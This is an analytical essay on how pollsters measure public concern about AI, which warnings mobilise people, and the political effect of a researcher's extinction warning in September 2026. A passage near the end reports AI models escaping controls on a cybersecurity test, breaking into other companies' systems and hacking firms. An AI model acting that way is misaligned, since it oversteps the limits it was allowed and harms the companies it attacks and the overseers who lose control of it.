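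Open questions have the opposite fault, because they favour broad complaints that come to mind at once and leave the pollster to sort the answers. A person who fears losing a job to AI may simply say "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment. Gallup also asks about problems "today", which may reduce mentions of AI, as it seems to reduce mentions of global warming. Gallup's figure probably understates how much people care about AI, much as AP-NORC's overstates it.

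These differences help explain how journalists could draw opposite lessons from one election. The day after the vote, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. Nine days later, Mills reported that AI had barely driven votes. A voter can count a nearby data centre among several top issues and still choose a candidate because of something else.

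Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the policy itself. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully claim a majority of more than three to one from the same 1,007 people. The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. This is a problem for those who want a pause, because legislators can nearly always offer something milder.

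Agree-or-disagree questions also inflate support because some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The off-switch statement gave them little reason to disagree, since it mentioned no drawbacks and did not specify how the switch would work. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of the institute's three statements about controlling AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on its eight other questions about federal oversight, which offered a rival policy or asked people to support or oppose a proposal. The questions covered different policies, so acquiescence may explain only part of the difference.

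Sponsors with an interest in a poll's results can influence them without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and the headline. The AI Policy Institute described its safety standards as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons and stopping AI from evading human control. Its no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An AI company could have described the same choice as red tape versus new medicines, and would probably have found less support for standards. The institute did publish its full wording and try several versions. Its finding of 65% support for required review is close to that of Navigator, a progressive polling project, which asked a plainer question and found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. About two-thirds is a safer estimate of support for regulation than 86%.

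### Whether low priority means low influence

Campaigners can fairly reply that AI's low score does not prove it lacks a constituency, because few issues ever top these lists. In Gallup's July poll, 1% of respondents named abortion, and 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change. Less than 0.5% named guns, and nobody named Social Security, the public pension system. Politicians are wary of all these subjects because each has voters or organisations that will punish decisions they dislike.

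A small group can also decide a close race if its members change their votes. If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin would move by two percentage points. But Cygnal's 1% are people who named AI as what drove their vote, and they may have backed the party they would have chosen anyway. Polls like these are therefore weak evidence of how many people switch.

*UK Compass* found that supporters of AI regulation in Britain vote more, and take more part in politics generally, than other Britons, which is encouraging for campaigners. In American gun politics, the opponents of regulation had that advantage. Age may explain some of the British pattern, since people over 55 are the most concerned about AI and also vote more. The report also argues that anxiety about AI is reshaping the electoral map, because voters who have left the governing Labour Party are more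 concerned than those who have stayed. This is weak evidence, since losing faith in those in charge might well lead people both to abandon the government and to distrust AI.

Opinion can also lie dormant until an event or an opponent's campaign activates it. The political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion and thought that sensible politicians try to anticipate it. In June 2022, for example, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy (Gallup 2022). The figure had dropped 17 points by October, but Congress passed a gun law while concern was high. Wide agreement on AI could help pass a law in the same way if a disaster or scandal made the subject urgent and somebody had a bill ready.

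Few senior congressional staff seem to have expected AI to matter much to voters in the 2026 midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mamo noticed that the sitting governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen their private polling. Since Democrats did well across the country, it is hard to tell how many votes the issue won them. The sitting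 governors' change of tone is better evidence of the issue's influence, because they would have had less reason to change if they thought voters didn't care.

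## Which warnings make people willing to act

Most people who worry about AI never do anything about it. Two experiments, one American and one British, compared warnings that might change that, and warnings about human extinction did badly in both. Some campaigners have concluded that they should lead with other harms, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and build from there towards protection against catastrophe. The experiments are good evidence that extinction is a weak opening message for the average person, but much weaker evidence that this strategy would work.

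### Eighteen messages in the United States

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling.

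A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of four and falls when they pick it as the worst, so a score of zero means people picked it as best and worst about equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored almost equally well, which suggests the wording mattered less there. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People picked the other three themes as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest.

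Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group. In their detailed results, however, it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The forced choice stops people from calling every message compelling, as they often do on rating scales. But it only compares messages with each other. Someone who would march over any of the 18 messages and someone who would act on none of them can give identical answers. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all six would have led many people to protest.

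Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health did poorly largely because of one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme scored about zero. Better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk by as much.

Two of the themes cover catastrophic AI risk, since an attack with an AI-designed weapon could also cause mass death. Messages about such weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current security worries raised the scores. So only the most general form of the warning did worst. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study with a similar result. Its most compelling story had an identifiable victim, killed or hurt by a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was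 hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. The study examined how people perceive risks, not what they do about them, but it suggests that being abstract may weaken a warning more than being set in the future does.

In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker could therefore find the message about jobs the most compelling of the four and respond by signing up for a course instead of taking political action.

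### The people who might act first

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who would be easiest to mobilise. They used an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. The analysts combined overlapping answers into a few broader dimensions and sorted the respondents into 20 groups with similar views. Five groups stood out as more willing to take civic action and either more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work.

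Two of the five groups get most of the attention. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI a lot and protest much more often than other people. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost all of their job. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, richer and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. About 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

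Together these groups make up roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries, which would be a respectable size for an issue public. However, Seismic identified them in a different survey from the one that tested the messages, so the test does not show which warnings move them. The World Guardians might well respond better than most people to warnings of catastrophe, since they already worry about things that will mainly happen to others.

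*UK Compass* gives another reason to distrust averages. It sorts Britons into six mindsets according to how they think and feel about AI, and these mindsets predict how people respond to messages more reliably than age, class or any other single demographic trait.

### Eleven arguments in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a larger experiment in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. According to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the experiment used 11 arguments, covering harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

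Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The lab probably scaled the other arguments against the strongest one, since the top score is exactly 100. On such a scale, the gap between 14 and 100 could represent a large or a modest difference in willingness to act. The scores don't show what percentage of readers would act, or that an environmental warning recruits seven times as many activists as a warning about extinction.

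By the end of the experiment, more than a quarter of the participants had also signed a petition for AI regulation. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding appeal on Manifund, shows that the lab had planned from the start to measure actions as well as intentions. But that figure covers all participants, whatever they had read, so it doesn't show which warning produced the signatures. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each, and signing rates would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between first and last place on the index is probably real, but the order in the middle may be due to chance.

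Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. This would help explain the scores, since it is easier to be angry with a company that drains a town's water than with a machine that does not exist yet. But PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that petitions expressing moral outrage often went viral yet failed to attract more signatures. The data are observational, so something other than outrage may be responsible. Leach, one of the researchers, suggested that condemning an injustice may satisfy people enough that signing feels unnecessary.

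The lab's findings appear in an article that urges climate groups and their funders to take up the fight against data centres. The article also promotes the Climate Emergency Fund, which helps fund the lab and has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. These interests are a reason to interpret the result carefully, but not to discard it, since it was preregistered. It also has some independent support from a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, in which Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that negative framing of AI's environmental effects increased support for regulating AI.

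Messages about extinction did poorly in both the American and the British message experiments, but otherwise the two agree on less than people who cite them together tend to assume. Messages about jobs came first in the American experiment and well behind the leader in the British one. The American experiment included no messages on the environment, and the British index had no separate entry for children. The wording and the measures also differed.

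### People who will talk about losing control

Trippenbach and colleagues explain that result with three ideas from psychology: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The researchers suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

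Climate research only partly supports the third idea. Campaigners have long tried to make climate change feel closer by describing local and immediate effects. In a 2020 review, Maiella and colleagues found that people who felt closer to the problem generally did more about it, but some studies found no effect or the opposite.

The claim that people cannot engage looks too strong. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 people, 79% said they were more concerned after seeing about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar change at a Harvard University event in March 2026, which consisted of a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded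 AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted more.

The attendees started at 50% and had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they don't represent the general public. The second survey came immediately after the event, and nobody measured whether the attendees later acted.

Conversations with strangers avoid some of that self-selection. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a volunteer with no canvassing experience worked with two friends, ringing doorbells and approaching people in parks in New York and New Jersey. Nearly everyone worried about superhuman AI becoming too powerful to control. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether companies should develop it, only two were content with current rules or wanted development to go as fast as possible.

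The volunteer reports two problems with a question that asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Some who hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they had heard "more powerful AI" and missed the word "limits". Others said less likely because they distrusted all politicians. Pollsters who ask about AI and votes should probably worry about both problems.

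A more experienced canvasser, with about 160 hours of practice, got a similar reception in Manhattan while campaigning for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety rules. About nine in ten voters in these conversations stayed for the whole discussion of AI, including the suggestion that people could lose control of it. The canvasser had never seen an issue get that much interest.

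But the canvasser did not ask voters whether extinction worried them more than unemployment, and thought that telling people they would all die soon would only discourage them. Sceptical readers of the canvasser's account suggested that most people take "losing control" of AI to mean that companies, governments and employers will use it in ways that ordinary people can't stop. Voters may therefore have been agreeing with a different warning from the one the canvasser meant.

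None of this overturns the two experiments, because people can be willing to discuss a danger, and even believe in it, yet be more willing to act on another.

### Whether to stop leading with extinction

The advice to lead with something else depends on people doing roughly what they say they would do. ScienceToStartup summarises two preregistered experiments, with 14,779 people, that give reason to doubt this. Conversational AI changed participants' attitudes and persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate to charity, but its success at changing attitudes did not correlate with its success at changing behaviour. The most convincing warning about AI may likewise not be the one that gets people to act.

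Campaigners could test which warnings make people act. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, involving more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the words and images in messages about local climate talks and counted who clicked on a link to attend. Clicking the link is much closer to attending than choosing between four sentences in an online survey is, though it doesn't show that someone attended. A group that campaigns on AI could run a similar trial with one message about jobs and another about extinction, and count how many people came after seeing each.

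The speaker may matter as well as the message. Brodeur and colleagues found little difference between a scientist and a journalist as the source of information about AI. But both are strangers with professional authority, and research on elections since the 1940s has found that people are influenced most by those they know in their own communities. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that safety groups are now trying social media creators as messengers. Someone who has just left an AI company might be more persuasive than any of these messengers.

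Both experiments also reflect the news at the time. The American one came two months after widespread coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and focus group participants kept mentioning the case. In Britain, anger about children's safety surged in the written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. No comparable story about extinction was in the news at the time. Both experiments predate an insider's warning about AI that went viral in September 2026, so their rankings may be out of date.

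Averages can also mislead because a cause needs some people who will give up their weekends for years, and they may respond to a message that doesn't move most others. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community, but they treat its members as unusual. Those members probably are unusual, but so were the people who ran the nuclear freeze campaign. Neither experiment measured who would still be active a year later.

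The biggest gap in the argument is what the new recruits would support. Suppose, generously, that the British index is proportional to the number of people who act, so that an environmental warning recruits 100 people for every 14 recruited by a warning about extinction. Suppose too that everyone who joins because of extinction supports measures against catastrophe. The environmental warning then produces more supporters of those measures only if more than 14% of its recruits come to support them. For job loss, which scored 58, the threshold is 24%. These thresholds are low enough that leading with nearer harms could easily be the better choice, but that depends on how far concern about one harm carries over to another.

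### Whether concern carries over

There is very little evidence that concern about nearer harms leads to concern about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with nearer harms, but they say the step from there to catastrophe is "not automatic".

Public anger about chatbots and suicide could plausibly lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules and inspectors could later cover more dangerous systems. Campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmentalism, and worries about AI might merge in the same way. But legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and the public might then lose interest.

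On this account, a law passed to address one harm can later be used against another, even if its supporters never change their minds. A parent who wants chatbots tested for their effects on teenagers may never think about extinction, but the testing agency could still help prevent it if the law is broad enough. Britain's Online Safety Act is a partly encouraging example. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, helped bring about the act, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots, which is a long way from the original harm. But the act still doesn't give the regulator power over the development of dangerous systems.

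California, by contrast, addressed catastrophic risk without relying on concern about chatbots. In 2025 it passed one law on companion chatbots and another requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The second law followed a stronger bill on advanced AI that the governor had vetoed the year before.

Most of the evidence that concern about one AI risk carries over to others is correlational. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who fear AI becoming uncontrollable also tend to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. One worry could lead to another, or some people could simply distrust technology and the authorities. Search data offer slight evidence that concern does carry over. In August 2025, when coverage of Adam Raine's death sent searches for "AI suicide" sharply upwards, searches for "AI extinction" and "AI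 regulation" also rose. Searches for regulation had stayed near zero after the major public warnings about extinction in 2023. However, looking something up is a very small commitment, and the searchers may have already been worried.

Experiments have tested the other direction, whether warnings about catastrophe affect concern about nearer harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. So campaigners who talk about extinction probably aren't undermining those who talk about bias or jobs. This is somewhat reassuring for a coalition of the two groups, but it does not show that people who join because of jobs will stay to campaign about extinction.

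Actual campaigns have mostly remained separate rather than joining into a wider movement. Waging Nonviolence (2025) cites resistance that made Google withdraw from one programme, and protests after Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. Each campaign concerned a specific harm.

People with different worries may also want incompatible things. People in Uruguay objected to a planned Google data centre that would have used two million gallons of drinking water a day. ZNetwork reports that the project went ahead after Google made it smaller and gave up water cooling. Those changes helped people worried about water, but not people worried about what the computers are for. A pause in AI development could be more divisive. If it caused a recession, people who had joined to protect their jobs would have good reason to oppose it.

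## What the alarm of September 2026 changed

In September 2026 a blunt warning that AI could kill everyone dominated the headlines, although warnings of that kind had done worst in both message experiments. The episode is the nearest thing so far to a natural experiment on whether a warning about extinction can hold the public's attention. Over the following weeks more people ranked AI among their priorities, and campaigners gained recruits. But opinions about AI itself barely changed, and talks on a law stalled before the end of the month. The warning's effect is hard to isolate because several other alarming events occurred at about the same time.

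### Seven posts and their audience

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

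Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies to Coxon from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems want what people want them to. Within an hour and a half he had publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Others at Anthropic and a former Google DeepMind researcher also backed Coxon. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not put a number on the risk of extinction but called the pace of development frightening. By the next night Coxon had appeared on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

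The opening post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, 2026). Three days later it had 169 million, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), so nearly nine-tenths of those views came in the first two days. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

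Hubinger's reply had 40 million views by 10 September, compared with 24 million for Coxon's post about the end of the decade. Posts further down a thread usually get fewer views, but people may also have been struck by hearing it from someone who still worked there.

The story also reached people who do not follow technology. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend of Forlini's who covers local arts asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The story was still news a week later, when *TIME* published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026).

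### Opinion moved less than priority

The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll taken from 17 to 20 September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a gap of around four points, so the rise may not be real. The Quinnipiac University Poll found no clear change between March and late September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

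Americans' opinion of AI had been getting worse well before Coxon resigned. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was growing among young adults.

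YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a more dramatic impression. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But the same series had already found widespread worry in the spring. In March, YouGov (2026) reported that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, three times as many as expected them to be positive. By May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought development was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in October was a little lower. The two pollsters may have worded the question differently, so the lower figure is not evidence that concern fell, but it does not suggest a surge either.

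Two polls from 2026 don't establish that fear of extinction rose sharply over the summer, because they seem to have measured different things. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In mid-September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), but many people think AI could end humanity without thinking it likely. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

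The earlier figure is an unreliable baseline in any case. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News from October 2025 in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Half of those people are unlikely to have changed their minds by June. The two surveys more likely differed in their wording or in whom they asked, and such differences can easily outweigh the effect of one week's news.

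YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its results with YouGov's own figures from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Because the comparison covers three years, much of the change may have come before September.

The priority people gave AI changed faster. Its climb on Navigator's list sped up after August, and the ten-point rise by October is far too large to be chance in samples of about 1,000. The warning may have made people think more about something they mostly already believed. This was possible for a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll, who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

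Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after the thread, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

### New recruits

Pause AI UK wants the British government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Two people attended its first protest, in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a report in a local London newspaper. Joseph Miller, its director, said the group had been growing steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

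Foot does not say where the figure comes from or what signing up involved. Leaving an email address takes a few seconds and much less commitment than paying a subscription. The numbers are also small compared with the audience. Even 90,000 people would be fewer than one in 500 British adults, a much smaller share than signed the American petitions for a nuclear freeze, though those were signed over a longer time.

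Still, this is the best evidence so far that talk of extinction can recruit supporters, even if it has little effect on the average person. If a tenth of the new supporters became active, Pause AI UK would have thousands of volunteers. Some of the new supporters may have joined because AI agents hacked companies, which Foot also mentions, rather than because of Coxon.

Louise Haigh, deputy to the prime minister, told the annual congress of Britain's trade unions on 15 September that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after that week's warnings.

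### Three weeks in the Senate

Less than two days after the thread, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Senators do not usually draft a bill that quickly, so they had probably begun before Coxon resigned, though he may have sped them up.

The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

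That last provision gives reason to doubt that alarm alone brought the parties together. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) presents Republican Ted Cruz joining Democrat Amy Klobuchar in support of the bill as something years of hearings had failed to achieve. But Cruz had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and had lost a vote on it by 99 to 1. A federal law overriding state rules would have given him much of what he wanted.

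Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also used the alarm to press congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Congress had moved faster after the Uvalde shooting, but it was responding then to deaths that had already happened, whereas in September 2026 legislators were responding to a forecast, with the election a few weeks away.

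### October and after

Public attention outlasted the Senate talks, since Navigator's figure was still rising in early October. But if Cygnal's poll is right, AI drove very few votes when Americans went to the polls eight weeks after the thread.

SmarterArticles took a gloomier view on 12 October, asking why nobody had acted. The essay describes someone who reads about a one-in-ten chance of extinction and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. It cites the Yahoo News survey, in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but that survey was a year old and can't show how people reacted in September. People can also consistently use today's chatbots and want the government to restrain future ones, just as drivers can favour speed limits. And some people had acted, at least by filling in a sign-up form.

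By early December, less than three months had passed since the alarm began. Even the nuclear freeze movement took longer than that to fade, so it is too early to say whether this alarm will last.

### A warning without instructions

Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and he produced no emails or screenshots to show that his employers had been reckless. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini's complaint is a serious one for anyone who hopes to turn worry into action.

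Coxon did not have to supply a remedy himself, however, because Pause AI UK already had one and senators had a draft. Miller argues that Pause AI UK asks less of people than climate campaigners do, since nobody has to use less energy. Coxon's thread gave both groups an audience they had been unable to find on their own. His central claim was about what AI researchers believe, and several of them promptly confirmed it, though their agreement does not show that the belief is correct.

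Some sceptics suspected the alarm was a marketing stunt, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and Anthropic was planning to go public. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he would give up his stake in the company for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. If the alarm was marketing, it did not win over investors. Ya Libnan reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development.

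Security specialists had a different objection. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. He also conceded that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less confident in the old methods, because engineers developed them against human attackers, not 10,000 agents working together. If the public comes to see the danger as ordinary hacking, it may accept ordinary cybersecurity as a sufficient response.

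### Separating the warning from the summer

Coxon's resignation may not explain every change in opinion after 8 September, because other events could also have had an effect. In July, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models the same month, and a fourth in the week that Coxon resigned. OpenAI's head of research published an essay about his fears for humanity that week as well. Chief executives then called for a slowdown, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says their calls added to the surge of attention. Meanwhile, election candidates were arguing about data centres.

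These causes also affected one another. Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak out, and his warning may have emboldened the executives. The warning might have done little without the incidents, so it may not make sense to consider its effect separately.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 offers a rough comparison. Leike, a more senior safety researcher, left with a public warning that got about six million views, one twenty-eighth of Coxon's total by paddo's count. But Leike complained mainly that safety had taken second place to products. He did not say that AI could kill everyone within a few years, and no AI agent had yet broken into another company. Coxon's larger audience could be due to his bluntness, to better timing or to both. Campaigners would like to know which, because they can copy only his bluntness.

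A before-and-after comparison without a control group is most useful when it finds little change. The incidents, the resignation and the executives' statements should all have made people warier of AI. If people answered Quinnipiac's question about harm much the same way in late September as in March, the warning probably had little effect on that opinion, unless something else was making them warmer towards AI at the same time. The timing of the sign-ups is also informative, because neither a slow drift in opinion nor a break-in two months earlier would by itself bring tens of thousands of people to one campaign within days.

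Pollsters may already have better evidence if a survey happened to be in progress on 8 September. People who answered on the 7th and the 10th would differ little except in whether they could have heard the warning. Interviewing the same people again months later would show whether any effect lasted. Pause AI UK could learn as much by asking new supporters what led them to join and recording how many still turn up a year later.

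## Members, donors and marchers

More than 100,000 people have signed a statement against superintelligence, but the largest march for a pause drew about 1,000 at most. Every cause loses people as it asks more of them, so some gap between those numbers is normal. The number of people who take each harder step, and whether it is growing, is a better guide than the gap to whether a constituency is forming.

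Much of the evidence concerns PauseAI, an international federation of mostly volunteer groups. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 with an online chat server. It wants a pause in the development of the most powerful general-purpose systems, secured by a binding treaty. PauseAI UK belongs to the federation, but PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Two of the federation's organisers, da Rui and Fournes, described its record in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal from about June 2026. Other groups' figures also come mostly from the groups themselves, which have reasons to prefer high counts.

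### Signatures and emails

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. Signing takes a minute, and the signatories live all over the world. Even if 100,000 of them had been American, that would have averaged only about 230 per House district.

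Team Human's autumn 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. It asks for a postcode so that organisers can send each signature to the right representative. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels. The online creators who lead the campaign have more than 300 million subscribers in total, a measure of their potential reach that counts anyone who follows several of them more than once.

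PauseAI has had less success with its own statements. A member of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, raised this in reply to da Rui and Fournes, asking why people who evidently agree that AI should slow down don't want to be associated with PauseAI. The member also recalled that ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the dangers of superintelligence, had about 100,000 newsletter subscribers. Fournes replied that the better-known groups reach more people because they have more money, and that some prominent scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a reputation for moderation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither rules out that many people find a pause, or a protest group, off-putting.

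Emails to legislators take slightly more effort. In early 2026, twelve PauseAI groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and their supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. A later French campaign about jobs produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails. PauseAI's tool lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. But if Gause is right that legislators learn more from protest that takes more effort, making emails easier to send also makes each one a weaker signal.

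Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives pay attention to the number of letters they receive, not the quality of the writing. That may be true where hardly anyone writes, and early emails can be influential there because there are so few others. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalled a politician's staff claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, and in Tasmania a single letter was enough to get the offer of a meeting.

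Politicians who already agree with campaigners may still want them to have more supporters. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

### Volunteers and paying members

By June 2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, though many applicants never become active. Da Rui and Fournes say newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI could absorb them. An older, undated PauseAI tally lists more than 2,000 members of its online chat server but only a little over 100 volunteers.

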